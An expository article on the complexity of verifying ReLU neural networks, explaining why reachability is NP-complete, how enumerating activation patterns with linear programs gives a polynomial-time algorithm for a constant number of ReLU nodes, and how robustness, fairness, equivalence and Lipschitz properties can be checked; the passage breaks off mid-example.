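# Polynomial-time verification of neural networks with a bounded number of ReLU nodes: what the bound guarantees and what it does not

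## Neural networks, specifications and the reachability question

ReLU nodes are a widely used kind of artificial neuron. Deciding whether a neural network built from them can produce a forbidden output on some allowed input is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known for the general problem. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist for networks with a constant number of ReLU nodes, however many inputs, outputs and linear nodes they have.

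The question comes from software certification. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, which training fits to examples. Engineers can test it on more examples, but its inputs are real numbers, and an input that produces a bad output may lie between any two they tried. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work on that system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out faulty behaviour by the networks elsewhere. Verification aims for a proof that covers every allowed input.

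### What a network computes

A feedforward network arranges its nodes in layers. The input layer holds the numbers x₁, …, xₙ. Every later node takes the values v₁, …, vₘ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a constant (a weight), and adds another constant (the bias):

z = w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ + b

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) node then outputs max(0, z). It is active when it outputs z and inactive when it outputs 0. At z = 0 the two cases agree, so either name applies. An identity node outputs z unchanged. Values only move forward, so computing the network's output for a given input takes a single pass through the layers.

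The weights and biases are rational numbers, as they are in any network stored on a computer. The theory also needs this restriction, because an algorithm has to read the network before it can decide anything about it. The first version of the theorem below, from 2021, allowed real weights, but the 2022 journal version requires rational ones. N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the specification, so it grows with the number of connections and the number of digits in each weight. The total number of ReLU nodes, over all layers, is k.

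Identity nodes affect what k measures. An identity node can always be replaced by two ReLU nodes, one computing max(0, z) and the other max(0, −z), since the difference between the two is z. This replacement helps show that hardness results also hold for networks made of ReLU nodes alone. However, it adds two to k for every node replaced, so it is better to keep the identity nodes when an algorithm relies on a small k. Conventions on identity nodes differ. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies an activation function at every node, including the output nodes. If every activation function is ReLU, no output is ever negative, and the output nodes count towards k.

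### Reachability and safety

A specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, each of the form c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ d with rational constants. Negating the constants expresses a ≥ constraint, and combining ≤ and ≥ constraints with the same constants expresses an equation. The simplest specifications put a lower and an upper limit on each variable, which describes a box. More general ones can describe any convex region with flat sides.

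Reachability takes a network computing a function f, an input specification φ_in and an output specification φ_out. It asks:

Is there an input x such that φ_in(x) and φ_out(f(x)) are both true?

Let φ_out describe the outputs that must never occur. The network is safe if no input satisfying φ_in yields an output satisfying φ_out, which is the negation of reachability. If the answer to the reachability question is "no", this proves that the network is safe for all allowed inputs, of which there are usually infinitely many. A "yes" comes with an allowed input that produces a forbidden output, and anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on it.

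A toy controller shows both outcomes. Its inputs are the bearing b of the nearest obstacle, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and the obstacle's distance d, from 0 to 1. Its output s is a steering command, positive for right and negative for left. Two ReLU nodes compute h₁ = max(0, b) and h₂ = max(0, d − b), and an identity node outputs s = h₂ − 2h₁, so k = 2. The vehicle must never turn towards a nearby obstacle. For an obstacle close by on the right, the specification allows inputs with 0.2 ≤ b ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.5, and forbids outputs s ≥ 0.1 (a definite turn to the right). On these inputs h₁ is at least 0.2 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so s is at most −0.1. The answer is therefore "no", and the controller is safe in this respect.

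Extending the allowed distances to 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 changes the answer for the same network. With b = 0.2 and d = 1, the nodes give h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.8, so s = 0.4 and the vehicle steers right, towards a distant obstacle. Safety is therefore relative to a specification, and a proof for one set of inputs does not cover inputs outside that set.

Verifying the aircraft networks involves the same kind of question at a larger size. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers, and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five advisories, and the network advises the one with the lowest score. One property that Katz and colleagues checked requires the network to advise "strong right" when an intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away and approaching from the left, with limits on the angles and speeds as well. The property is violated if at least one of the other four advisories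 scores as low as "strong right" or lower. Because a single list of inequalities that must all hold can't express "at least one", the check is split into four reachability questions, one for each of the other advisories. If the answer to all four is "no", the property is proved.

Their tool, also called Reluplex, completed an exhaustive search for a violation in 19,355 seconds, a little over five hours, and found none. It used floating-point arithmetic, and the team monitored the rounding error but did not rule out that it could affect an answer. The tool found a counterexample to another property, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the team planned to have the network retrained. A third query timed out without an answer. Reluplex is a complete verifier in principle, meaning that it either proves the property or returns a counterexample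 if given enough time.

### The complexity classes involved

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length, such as N³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check, but no known method finds one significantly faster than trying all the groups.

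A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A proof of NP-completeness must therefore show both membership in NP and NP-hardness. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would give such an algorithm for all of them, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP is still open, but most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, as Basu and Sabin report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026).

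A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. Reachability is NP-complete, so safety, its complement, is coNP-complete. A bad input is a short proof that a network is unsafe. No general form of short proof is known for safe networks, which makes safety harder to certify, and none exists if NP and coNP are different classes, as most theorists expect. This asymmetry disappears within P, because a polynomial-time algorithm that decides a question also decides its opposite. The polynomial result for constant k therefore covers safety as well as reachability.

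The result relies on linear programming, which in its simplest form means determining whether some point satisfies a given list of linear inequalities, and in its fuller form means finding the best such point by some linear measure. Algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in the number of input bits, and the literature on reachability cites Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method. A network made only of identity nodes fits directly into this format, since each node contributes one linear equation. ReLU nodes do not fit because max(0, z) is a choice between two linear cases, and an algorithm has to search through these choices.

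An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every constant k might take Nᵏ steps or only 2ᵏ·N. With N equal to a million and k = 20, Nᵏ is 10¹²⁰, while 2ᵏ·N is about 10¹². A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if, like the second algorithm, some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in N whose degree does not depend on k. The function f may grow very fast, but it does not affect the exponent of N. Whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable depends on the choice of parameter. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves strong hardness results for several verification problems on ReLU networks when the parameter is the input dimension instead of k.

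Theorists have usually answered questions about how fast a function like f must grow by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The ETH concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a given formula. The formula is made of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n.

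The ETH has been refuted. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written in November, Fortnow refers to an "ETH-refutation algorithm" and discusses only whether some version of it could help in practice. Fortnow says it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique behind practical solvers for such formulas. Reachability is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on the ETH, and P versus NP remains unsolved. But some finer claims, of the form "no verifier can run in 2^o(k) times a polynomial", did assume the ETH. They might still be true, but they now need another argument.

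### Who proved what

Katz and colleagues stated that reachability is NP-complete in a 2017 appendix to their paper on Reluplex. To show membership in NP, they proposed guessing an input, running it through the network and checking the two specifications. To show hardness, they translated 3SAT formulas into networks. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska offered another proof in 2018.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the 2017 proof, though they saw "no reason to doubt the NP-completeness claim" itself. In the hardness half, a component meant to force the inputs close to 0 or 1 did not do so, and the 2018 proof had a related fault. The membership half did not show that a network that can reach a forbidden output can reach it from an input short enough to serve as a certificate. A certificate must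 have polynomial length, but an input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. An extended version of the Reluplex paper, published in 2021, fixed the hardness half but still lacked the membership argument.

Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof of NP membership by changing the certificate. They guess an activation pattern instead of the input, marking each of the k ReLU nodes as active or inactive. The pattern takes k bits, so the certificate is now known to have polynomial length. Once the pattern is fixed, every max(0, z) becomes a set of linear conditions, and the remaining problem is a linear program. The polynomial-time case follows easily because a network with a constant number of ReLU nodes has only a constant number of patterns to try, and the 2021 paper states it as a corollary.

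The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also closes the original gap. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length. So whenever a bad input exists, a short one does too, and the 2017 certificate is valid. The article extends the membership proof from ReLU to all piecewise linear (PWL) activation functions, those made of finitely many straight pieces, and concludes that "the parameter driving NP-hardness is the number of PWL nodes".

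Read literally, the 2022 corollary would limit the total number of nodes in the network, because the identity function is also piecewise linear, with a single piece. That would be a much weaker result. The proof does not need this limit, because there is nothing to guess for a node with one piece. The 2021 statement is more precise because it counts only ReLU nodes.

Wurm points out that membership in NP also follows from a theorem on the logic of real addition that Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985. The question of whether a piecewise linear network has a suitable input can be written as a sentence in that logic, and Sontag's theorem places all such sentences in NP. Unlike this general theorem, the activation pattern identifies the ReLU nodes as the source of the difficulty. When k = 0, the pattern is empty and one linear program decides reachability.

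## Why a fixed number of ReLU nodes makes verification polynomial

Solving 2ᵏ linear programs, one for each activation pattern, is enough to decide reachability for a network with k ReLU nodes. Each program is about as long as the network and its specification together, so if k is constant, the total running time is polynomial in N. The short proof is also an algorithm that a person can carry out by hand on a small network.

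### One linear program for each activation pattern

Each node has a variable v for its output. For each node after the input layer, z is again the weighted sum plus bias, now written in terms of the previous layer's variables. The weights and bias are fixed, so z is a linear expression in those variables. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Choose an activation pattern by marking each of the k ReLU nodes as active or inactive.
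2. For every identity node, write the equation v = z.
3. For every ReLU node marked active, write v = z and z ≥ 0. For every ReLU node marked inactive, write v = 0 and z ≤ 0.
4. Add the inequalities of φ_in, which restrict the input variables, and those of φ_out, which restrict the output variables.
5. Solve the resulting linear program. If it has a solution, answer "yes" and return the values of the input variables.
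6. If it has no solution, go back to step 1 with a new pattern. When all 2ᵏ programs have failed, answer "no".

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes step 3 as a change to the network itself. The identity function replaces every ReLU node marked active, and the constant 0 replaces every one marked inactive. The changed network has no ReLU nodes, so it computes a single affine function of its inputs, but it agrees with the original network only on some of them. For example, if a node marked active had a sum of −3, the changed network would pass on −3, while the original would pass on 0. The inequalities z ≥ 0 for active nodes and z ≤ 0 for inactive ones exclude inputs that don't match the markings.

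A "yes" is always correct. In any solution of the program for a given pattern, the sums in the first hidden layer depend only on the inputs, so they are the sums the real network would compute. An active node has z ≥ 0 and v = z, and an inactive node has z ≤ 0 and v = 0. In both cases v = max(0, z), so every variable in this layer also matches the real network. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the outputs. The input therefore satisfies φ_in, and its true output satisfies φ_out.

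The algorithm is also correct when it reports that no bad input exists. Suppose there is a bad input. Running the network on it gives a pattern in which each ReLU node is active if z ≥ 0 and inactive otherwise. The node values from this run satisfy every condition in the program for that pattern, so that program has a solution. Since the algorithm tries every pattern until it finds a bad input, it will find this one or another.

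The algorithm covers infinitely many inputs because the inputs are variables in each linear program. As Sälzer and Lange noted in 2021, only the states of the ReLU nodes need to be guessed. Adding a thousand inputs or identity nodes makes each program longer but doesn't increase the number of programs.

With a variable for every node, the length of each program also grows only in proportion to N. Each identity node contributes one equation, and each ReLU node contributes one equation and one inequality, with the node's own weights as coefficients. Eliminating the node variables and writing every condition in terms of the inputs would leave fewer variables, but the weights of successive layers would then multiply together, and the coefficients would get longer with depth.

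### A network with two ReLU nodes

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output node is an identity node, so k = 2 and there are four patterns. Maximising y in each program is more informative here than testing for one particular output. The two nodes switch along the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines are the diagonals of the square of allowed inputs and cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern.

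| h₁ | h₂ | Conditions | y | Largest y | Reached at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | every point from (1, 0) to (1, 1) |
| active | inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | (1, 0) |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 | the whole triangle |

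The maxima follow from the bounds on the inputs. When both nodes are active, the two sums add up to 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1 because x₁ is at most 1. When only h₁ is active, x₁ − x₂ is largest when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. When only h₂ is active, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is largest when both inputs are 1.

The largest output over the square is therefore 1. If the specification forbids outputs y ≥ 1.5, none of the four programs has a solution, so no forbidden output is reachable and the network is safe. If it forbids y ≥ 0.9, the program for the first pattern has a solution, and (1, 0) is a counterexample. Running the network on it gives h₁ = ReLU(1) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(0) = 0, so y = 1.

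h₁ reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and h₂ only at (1, 1), so they are never both 1. The linear programs account for this because both nodes share the same x₁ and x₂. A cruder method that bounded each node separately would use only the fact that h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1. This gives an upper bound of 2 on y, which doesn't rule out 1.5.

The example also shows why each program needs the sign conditions. Without them, the program for two active nodes would allow x₁ = 0 and return y = −1. The network's real output is never negative, so the verifier would report a false violation of a specification that forbids y ≤ −0.5.

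When a linear program has no solution, we can multiply some of its inequalities by suitable constants and add them up to get a contradiction. Goemans (2008), in *Advanced Algorithms*, uses this fact to show that both "yes" and "no" answers in linear programming have short certificates. In the example, with both nodes active, y ≥ 1.5 means that 2x₁ ≥ 2.5. Doubling the input limit x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, so 2.5 ≤ 2, which is a contradiction. One such contradiction for each of the four patterns proves that the network is safe. In general the proof has 2ᵏ parts, so networks with constant k have short safety proofs, even though no form of short proof is known for safe networks in general.

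### The running time

Each program takes poly(N) time to solve, so all 2ᵏ take 2ᵏ · poly(N). The exponent of N does not depend on k, so reachability is fixed-parameter tractable with k as the parameter.

The first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming was the ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan applied to the problem in 1979. It starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain the solutions. If the centre satisfies all the inequalities, it is a solution. Otherwise it violates one of them, so any solutions lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The method then takes the smallest ellipsoid around the half of the ellipsoid on that side and repeats.

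Goemans shows that with n variables, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by less than e^(−1/(2n+2)). The lecture slides *Linear Programming III* give the starting volume as 2^(cnL), where L is the number of bits in the program and c is a constant. Loosening the inequalities very slightly makes the solution set either empty or at least 2^(−cnL) in volume, so after about n²L steps the ellipsoid is too small to contain a nonempty solution set. For m inequalities, the slides give a total of O(mn³L) arithmetic operations on numbers of O(L) bits. Since m, n and L grow at most in proportion to N, one pattern takes on the order of N⁵ operations at worst. The method is important for its theoretical guarantee rather than its speed, and the slides advise against implementing it.

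Because L appears in this bound, weights with more digits can increase both the number of operations and the time each one takes. In November 2026 OpenAI solved the long-standing problem of removing the dependence of the number of operations on L, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of operations for each pattern can now depend only on the number of variables and inequalities, although each operation still takes longer on longer numbers.

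The same week, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. This rules out a polynomial bound for the textbook simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the solution set. The polynomial bound for verification does not rely on the simplex method, so it still holds. The practical effect on simplex solvers is also small. According to Huiberts, the smallest counterexample has a dimension of 10^(10¹⁹), and real solvers use many tricks that the textbook version lacks.

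The same proof works for the other piecewise linear activation functions in Sälzer and Lange's 2022 corollary. A function with p pieces gives each node p options, and each option adds one equation and the limits within which it applies. For example, a function that returns z when z is between −1 and 1, −1 when z is lower, and 1 when z is higher has three pieces. The total time is pᵏ · poly(N), where k is the number of nodes with at least two pieces.

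All the patterns also fit into a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU node gets a switch variable that is 0 when the node is active and 1 when it is inactive. The switch forces either the positive or the negative part of z to be 0, which requires a known bound on the absolute value of z. As Sälzer and Lange point out, such a bound is guaranteed to exist only if the specification limits every input. Enumerating the patterns works without this assumption. The single program is also no easier to solve in the worst case, because mixed-integer programming is NP-complete.

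### Ties and strict inequalities

The conditions for an active and an inactive node overlap at z = 0. In the example, the input (0.5, 0.5) makes both sums 0, so it belongs to all four patterns. The overlap is harmless because the node outputs 0 in either case, and all four formulas in the table give y = 0 for this input. Both conditions can therefore include z = 0, which is convenient because linear programs in their usual form allow ≤, ≥ and = but not strict inequalities.

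Activation functions with a jump require a strict inequality. For example, a step function outputs 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 when z < 0. If the program for the lower piece allowed z = 0, it could produce an output of 0 where the network outputs 1. To test whether z < 0 can hold, the program maximises a new variable t subject to z + t ≤ 0 and t ≤ 1. The condition can hold exactly when the maximum is positive.

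If several nodes have strict conditions, they can all share the same t. Sälzer and Lange instead give each node its own extra variable and minimise these variables together. A shared variable is safer, because a solver that optimises the sum of separate variables may return a point where one node's condition holds only with equality, even though another point satisfies every condition strictly.

Strict inequalities also arise in specifications. Suppose the rule in the example is that y must never exceed 1, so a violation means y > 1. Testing for y ≥ 1 instead would find the input (1, 0) and raise a false alarm. Maximising y in each program avoids this error. The largest value of y across the programs is exactly 1, so the rule holds.

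The same method works for a rule that consists of several inequalities on the outputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves this case by maximising the left-hand side of each inequality on every region and comparing the result with that inequality's upper bound. With r inequalities and one program per pattern for each, this takes r · 2ᵏ programs. The rule fails if any left-hand side is unbounded above on some region. When a violation requires several strict inequalities at once, such as y₁ > 0 and y₂ > 0, a shared t works again, with y₁ ≥ t and y₂ ≥ t.

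### Why a short counterexample always exists

If the example's specification forbids y ≥ 0.9, then (√0.9, 0) is a bad input, but √0.9 can't be written exactly with finitely many digits. However, (1, 0) is also a bad input and takes only a few bits to write. The 2017 membership proof by Katz and colleagues requires that whenever a bad input exists, there is one with a short description.

There is always one because of the corners of the solution set. Goemans writes a linear program in a standard form, with only equations and non-negative variables. Any linear program can be put in this form by adding a variable to each inequality for the gap between its two sides, and writing each variable that may be negative as the difference of two non-negative ones. Multiplying out the fractions makes the coefficients whole numbers. If a program in this form has a solution, its solution set has a corner.

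At a corner, the nonzero variables solve a square system of linear equations. Cramer's rule gives each of them as a fraction whose numerator and denominator come from determinants of the coefficients. In the example, the point (0.5, 0.5) is the corner where x₁ − x₂ = 0 meets x₁ + x₂ = 1. The determinant of the coefficients is 1 · 1 − (−1) · 1 = 2, which is the denominator of both coordinates.

We still have to show that determinants don't get too long. The absolute value of a determinant is the volume of the (generally slanted) box that the matrix's columns span, which is at most the product of the columns' lengths. Goemans uses this bound to show that the determinant has no more bits than the matrix. Every coordinate of a corner is therefore a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both below 2ᴸ, where L is at most the number of bits in the linear program, so writing down the whole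 corner takes a polynomial number of bits.

Reachability needs this fact for only one pattern. If a bad input exists, the linear program for its pattern has a solution, so it also has a short one. The input values in that short solution are a short counterexample. The solution also contains the values of all the other nodes, so running the network on this input never produces very long numbers.

Strict conditions don't change the conclusion, since the largest t is also reached at a corner. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* contains an explicit bound for networks with one hidden layer and d inputs. Every linear region that is not flat contains points whose coordinates are all between −2ᴮ and 2ᴮ, where B = 4d²(d + 1)(N + 1). With five inputs, B is 600(N + 1), so the number of digits in 2ᴮ grows linearly with N.

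### How large k can be

A bound on k, the number of ReLU nodes, applies to a family of networks, since any single network has a fixed number of them. If every network in the family has at most 20 ReLU nodes, or any other constant limit, the running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs, outputs, identity nodes and digits in the networks' parameters.

The number of ReLU nodes, k, can even grow slowly with N. If k is at most c · log₂ N for some constant c, then 2ᵏ is at most Nᶜ, and the total time is still polynomial. When N is a million, log₂ N is about 20, so c = 1 allows about 20 ReLU nodes and a million programs, while c = 2 allows about 40 nodes and 10¹² programs. If k grows like (log₂ N)², there can be N^(log₂ N) programs. The exponent then grows with N, so the time is no longer polynomial.

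A polynomial-time algorithm can still take a very long time to run. The table assumes that each linear program takes 1 millisecond to solve and that the answer is "no", which requires solving all of them.

| k | Linear programs for ReLU nodes | Time for ReLU nodes | Time for nodes with three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 second | about 1 minute |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 17 minutes | about 40 days |
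| 30 | about 1 billion | about 12 days | about 6,500 years |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | about 35 years | about 390 million years |

Every additional ReLU node doubles the time. The programs are independent, so a thousand computers could finish the k = 40 case in about 13 days. But a thousandfold increase in computing power only makes up for ten more ReLU nodes. Each program also takes longer for larger networks, so 1 millisecond is realistic only for small ones.

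Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLU nodes and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex completed an exhaustive search, so it can't have tried them one at a time. Practical tools can skip patterns that no input realises and avoid branching on nodes that are stable on the allowed inputs. Whether some algorithm can improve on 2ᵏ in the worst case is a separate question. The ETH can no longer settle it, because Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis.

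### What the limit on ReLU nodes costs

A network with k ReLU nodes has at most 2ᵏ affine pieces, because it computes a single affine function for each activation pattern. The two-node example reaches this limit with its four formulas. A network with ten ReLU nodes has at most 1,024 pieces, however many inputs and identity nodes it has, so it can't represent a function with more pieces.

The restriction is most severe when every hidden node is a ReLU node, as in many standard designs. The hidden layers then contain k nodes in total, so there are at most k hidden layers, each with at most k nodes. The first hidden layer computes at most k weighted sums of the input, and later layers receive only the results, so any two inputs with the same sums produce the same output.

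A classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels, with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU nodes and ten outputs, has 784 inputs and 15,880 weights. Verifying it takes at most about a million linear programs for each reachability question. Doubling the image resolution in each dimension would quadruple the number of pixels and make each program longer, but the number of programs would stay the same. The hidden layer would still reduce each image to 20 numbers. With k fixed, such a network can grow only in its input dimension, its output dimension and the number of digits in its weights and biases, though the specification can also grow.

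Identity nodes relax this restriction somewhat, since they can carry information past the ReLU nodes. Everything between the ReLU nodes is linear, so each output has the form

y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c + u₁h₁ + … + uₖhₖ

where h₁, …, hₖ are the outputs of the ReLU nodes and the other letters, apart from the inputs, are constants. The network can therefore use all of its inputs in a linear way, but it has only k places where it can depart from linearity. Sälzer and Lange were themselves pessimistic about the practical value of such restrictions. They considered it unlikely that anyone would find a non-trivial class of networks and specifications that is both relevant in practice and decidable in polynomial time.

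## Properties that can be decided for networks with few ReLU nodes

Solving a modest number of linear programs for each activation pattern answers many practical questions about a network, such as whether a small change to an image can change its label, or whether a compressed network still behaves like the original. This takes polynomial time when k is constant.

### Local robustness

A classifier has one output for each class and assigns each input to the class with the highest output. It is locally robust at an input x̄ if every input close to x̄ gets the same class as x̄. If "close" means that each coordinate differs from that of x̄ by at most ε, the allowed inputs satisfy x̄ᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ x̄ᵢ + ε. These inequalities describe a box, so they can serve directly as φ_in.

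Suppose x̄ has class j. Robustness fails if yᵢ exceeds yⱼ for some other class i anywhere in the box. The algorithm therefore maximises yᵢ − yⱼ for each other class i and each activation pattern, which takes (m − 1) · 2ᵏ linear programs for m classes. With ten classes and 12 ReLU nodes, that is 36,864 programs, or about 37 seconds at 1 millisecond each. If every maximum is negative, the network is robust at x̄. If the largest maximum is exactly 0, there is a tie, and robustness depends on the classifier's tie-breaking rule.

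The result depends on how we measure distance. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, points out that only two of the usual distances lead to linear constraints: the largest change in any coordinate, which gives the box, and the sum of the absolute changes. A Euclidean ball has a curved boundary. A proof for a box that contains the ball also covers the ball, but a counterexample might lie in the box but outside the ball.

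### Properties that compare two runs

Local robustness has a fixed reference input, but other properties compare two inputs that can both vary. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, check such properties by self-composition. They place two copies of the network side by side, one with inputs x and the other with inputs x′, and treat them as a single network. The input specification can then contain inequalities that link x to x′, and the output specification can compare the outputs y and y′. The combined network has 2k ReLU nodes and 4ᵏ activation patterns, so the number of patterns is still constant when k is constant.

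Global robustness extends local robustness to all inputs. The obvious definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class. Boetius and Leue (2023) observe in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that this forces the network to give every input the same class. If a classifier uses two classes, inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between them can be arbitrarily close.

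One way to avoid this problem is to limit the change in an output instead. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, require that whenever two inputs in a given box are within ε of each other, a chosen output differs by at most δ. We can decide this by maximising y − y′ for each of the 4ᵏ patterns. Swapping x and x′ covers differences in the other direction.

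Athavale and colleagues also compare the classes of two inputs, but only when the network is confident about at least one of them. They define confidence as the highest probability after a softmax, which turns each output yᵢ into a probability proportional to e^(yᵢ). The exponentials aren't linear, so the team approximates them with piecewise linear functions.

A simpler linear condition requires the largest output to exceed every other output by some margin. If the confidence is above κ, every other class has a probability below 1 − κ, so the largest output exceeds each of the others by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)), which is about 2.2 for κ = 0.9. A proof for all inputs with at least this margin therefore covers all inputs with a confidence above 0.9. With more than two classes, this margin doesn't guarantee a confidence of 0.9, so the actual confidence of any counterexample has to be checked.

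For each pattern, this version needs one program for every ordered pair of different classes, one for x and one for x′. Ten classes give 90 pairs, so a network with 12 ReLU nodes needs about 1.5 billion programs. At 1 millisecond each, they would take 17 days, compared with 37 seconds for local robustness.

Fukuda and colleagues avoid this enumeration by bounding the difference between corresponding nodes in the two copies and splitting the problem on the sign of that difference. On 817 verification problems, their tool solved more cases than the methods they compared it with. However, it is not a complete verifier, because its bounds are approximate and can produce false alarms.

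Three other properties use the same two copies with different links between the inputs.

**Monotonicity.** Rules for credit scoring can require that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. The input specification sets x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for that factor and makes all other inputs equal, and a violation is y > y′. Boetius and Leue's formal definition of monotonicity leaves the other inputs free. Taken literally, it prevents the output from depending on any input except the i-th, because two input vectors with the same xᵢ can be compared in either order and so must have the same output.

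**Counterfactual fairness** requires that changing a protected attribute, such as sex, does not change the class. Wurm's 2026 paper formalises the change as a linear map on that coordinate. If the attribute is coded as 0 or 1, the map replaces t with 1 − t. The check again needs up to 90 programs per pattern for ten classes. It detects only direct use of the attribute, so a network that uses postcode as a proxy for the attribute can still pass.

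**Non-interference** requires that the output not depend on secret inputs. The two copies of the network share their public inputs but have separate secret ones, and any difference between their outputs is a violation. Wurm considers this too strict for trained networks, since a network will pick up a slight dependence if the secret correlates with anything in its training data. To allow for this, we can search for a difference greater than some tolerance δ, which keeps every program linear.

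### Equivalence of two networks

Engineers often shrink a network by removing nodes (pruning) and then retrain it. To prove that the new network behaves like the old one, we can give both the same inputs and subtract their outputs using identity nodes, as Wurm did in 2024. If the networks have k₁ and k₂ ReLU nodes, the combined network has 2^(k₁+k₂) activation patterns.

A pruned network usually does not match the original exactly. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, study two weaker requirements. One is ε-equivalence, which requires the outputs to differ by less than ε. If this bound applies to each output separately, checking it takes two linear programs per output and activation pattern, one for each sign of the difference. With ten outputs, comparing a network of 12 ReLU nodes with a pruned version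 of 8 takes about 21 million programs, or roughly 6 hours.

Top-1 equivalence only requires both networks to predict the same class. For each class j, the algorithm restricts the inputs to those where the old network predicts j, then maximises the amount by which each other class's score exceeds j's in the new network. With ten classes, this requires 90 programs per pattern and takes about 26 hours in the same example.

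The 2021 method sends the whole input set through the first network, splitting it wherever a node switches, and then sends each piece through the second network. It therefore considers only the combinations of patterns that some input produces. When the two networks are very similar, corresponding nodes switch along almost the same boundary, which leaves thin pieces where rounding errors can cause the solver to return a wrong result. The tool uses exact rational arithmetic to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

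When two networks are similar, it can be faster to bound the differences between their corresponding nodes directly. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, did this for pruned networks that classify particle jets and measured a median speedup of more than 300-fold over a leading general verifier. They found the technique did not help with top-1 equivalence.

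### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network with one output is the largest possible ratio of the change in output between two inputs to the distance between them. The network is affine on each linear region, and its gradient there is the list of coefficients of the inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that the Lipschitz constant equals the largest size of any gradient on a full-dimensional region, meaning one with an interior. If distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

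In the two-node example from the previous section, the four formulas for y were 2x₁ − 1, x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 0. Their gradients have sizes 2, 2, 2 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 2. Changing each input by at most 0.1 therefore changes y by at most 0.2.

This calculation needs only one copy of the network. A straight line between two inputs passes through a series of regions, and the output can't change faster along it than it does in the steepest region. The algorithm computes the gradient for each of the 2ᵏ patterns and uses a linear program to test whether that pattern's region has an interior. It has one exactly when all its inequalities, apart from any that reduce to 0 ≥ 0, can hold strictly at once. The linear program tests this using the shared variable t from the previous section.

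Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give an example that shows why this test is necessary. The function

2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

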